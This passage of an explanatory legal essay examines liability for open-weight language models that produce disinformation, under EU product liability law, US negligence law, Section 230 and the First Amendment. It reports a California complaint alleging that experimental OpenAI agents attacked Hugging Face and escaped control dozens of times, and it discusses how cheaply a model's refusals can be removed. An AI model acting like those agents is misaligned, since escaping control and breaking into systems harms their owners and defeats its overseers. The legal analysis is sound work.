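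The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who uploads a model as a hobby would be exempt, as would most non-profit organisations. It is harder to predict whether a company would be. Putting software in an open repository isn't commercial in itself, but supplying a free product for business reasons can be. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services might therefore be liable. If another business builds an exempt model into a paid chatbot, that business, not the original developer, is liable for the model's defects.

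Suppose a company is not exempt, and a campaigner uses its new model to write a fake vaccine study. A parent believes the study, and their unvaccinated child catches measles. The directive covers personal injury, which includes measles, but the family would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts will consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including some misuse. The directive's examples of misuse are an inattentive machine operator and a child, both very different from deliberate fraud.

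The family would also have to overcome the rule that information is not a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) applied a similar rule under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a severe skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, though the publisher might still be liable under other rules if it was at fault.

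The fake study is like the horseradish article because the parent received only a text. A parent who got the same falsehood from a chatbot would have a better case, because they were using the software when it gave them the wrong answer. No court could have settled this under the new directive, because it does not yet apply to any product.

If a court did find the model defective, the directive would not let the developer reduce its liability by blaming the campaigner when the defect and the campaigner's act together caused the damage. This is almost the opposite of the moral excuse that misuse is other people's fault. The developer also could not rely on a disclaimer in its licence.

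### Models that somebody has altered

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it becomes its manufacturer. This would probably cover a business that removes a model's refusals and sells access to the result. The original developer could also argue that the model was not defective when released.

However, the directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer consented to it, and an open licence gives everyone permission to alter the model. An injured person could argue that this permission leaves the original developer liable. The developer could answer that permission to adapt a model is not consent to removing its safeguards. That answer would be more convincing if the licence stated this limit.

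A developer that never included refusals can't use this defence, because the campaigner did not have to alter anything. Safeguards that people can easily remove may therefore be worth including for legal reasons, even if they stop few propagandists.

The AI Act requires much less of people who alter models than of those who develop them. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Removing a model's refusals needs a tiny fraction of that computing power.

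Under AB 316, a California law passed in 2025, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, so the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and someone who alters its model. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by treating a business that substantially modifies an AI system as its developer. Neither measure was written specifically for open-weight models.

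### Negligence in the United States

Someone in the United States who sued the developer over harm from disinformation would probably claim negligence under state law. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injury.

Someone else's deliberate wrongdoing often breaks the causal link between carelessness and injury. But according to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, it does not break the link if the risk of that wrongdoing is the reason the defendant's conduct was careless. The family could argue that a safeguard against fabrication is meant to prevent fake studies. The developer could reply that it had no duty to protect strangers from what other strangers write, that the campaigner would have removed the safeguard, and that the parent already distrusted vaccines.

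American courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers liable for dangerous information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court suggested, though, that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

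In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims that the design of Character.AI's chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling came early in the case and concerned a service the company itself ran, so it offers limited help to someone suing over a fake study written with a downloaded model.

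### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provides. A social media platform can normally rely on it when a campaigner posts a fake study. The developer of the language model that wrote the study has a weaker claim, because the protection doesn't cover anyone partly responsible for creating the information. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI-written text for this reason.

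A developer could argue that the campaigner is the real author because the model only responded to a request. This argument seems more plausible when the campaigner supplied the false claim than when the model invented the study. The developer of a downloaded model would also have to show that they provide an online service, and a model running on someone's laptop doesn't obviously involve one. The Supreme Court has not decided either point.

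The First Amendment restricts what the government can require. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. Governments can still punish fraud and defamation. A supplement seller who lies about vaccines to make sales therefore has much less protection than a campaigner with nothing to sell.

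In 2022 California made it professional misconduct for doctors to give patients false information about Covid-19 that contradicted "contemporary scientific consensus". A federal judge blocked the law in January 2023 because that phrase was too vague, and the state later repealed it. A law requiring models to follow the consensus on vaccines would probably meet the same objection. A law aimed at invented studies and quotations would be clearer, but it could still be challenged under *Alvarez*, and courts might treat publishing weights as speech.

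### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

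California is suing OpenAI under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It accuses the company of endangering the public and making deceptive claims about safety, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The facts are very different from those of an open release. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so there was no outside propagandist whose choices could break the causal link. It could also have monitored the agents and shut them down, unlike the developer of an open-weight model. The harm was a series of break-ins, which raise none of the free speech problems that false articles do. The state also complains that, for testing, OpenAI removed safeguards it kept in its public models, so the case doesn't concern a public release without safeguards.

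Other states' suits are no closer to the case of an openly released model, because they concern services the companies run themselves. Florida's suit against OpenAI concerns ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Kentucky accuses Character.AI of inadequate safeguards for children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

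Still, a state might try a similar approach against an open-weight developer. In a public nuisance case, it would not have to trace one child's measles to one fake study, the hardest part of a negligence claim. But it would probably need to show more than that the developer supplied the model. A California appeals court that upheld nuisance liability for lead paint in 2017 relied on evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. A developer that advertised an "uncensored" model to anti-vaccine groups would be much more exposed to such a claim than Meta, which promoted Galactica as a tool for science.

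A developer that promised safeguards and left them out would also risk a deception claim like the one OpenAI now faces. Mistral said openly that its model had no moderation, so it would be harder to accuse of deception.
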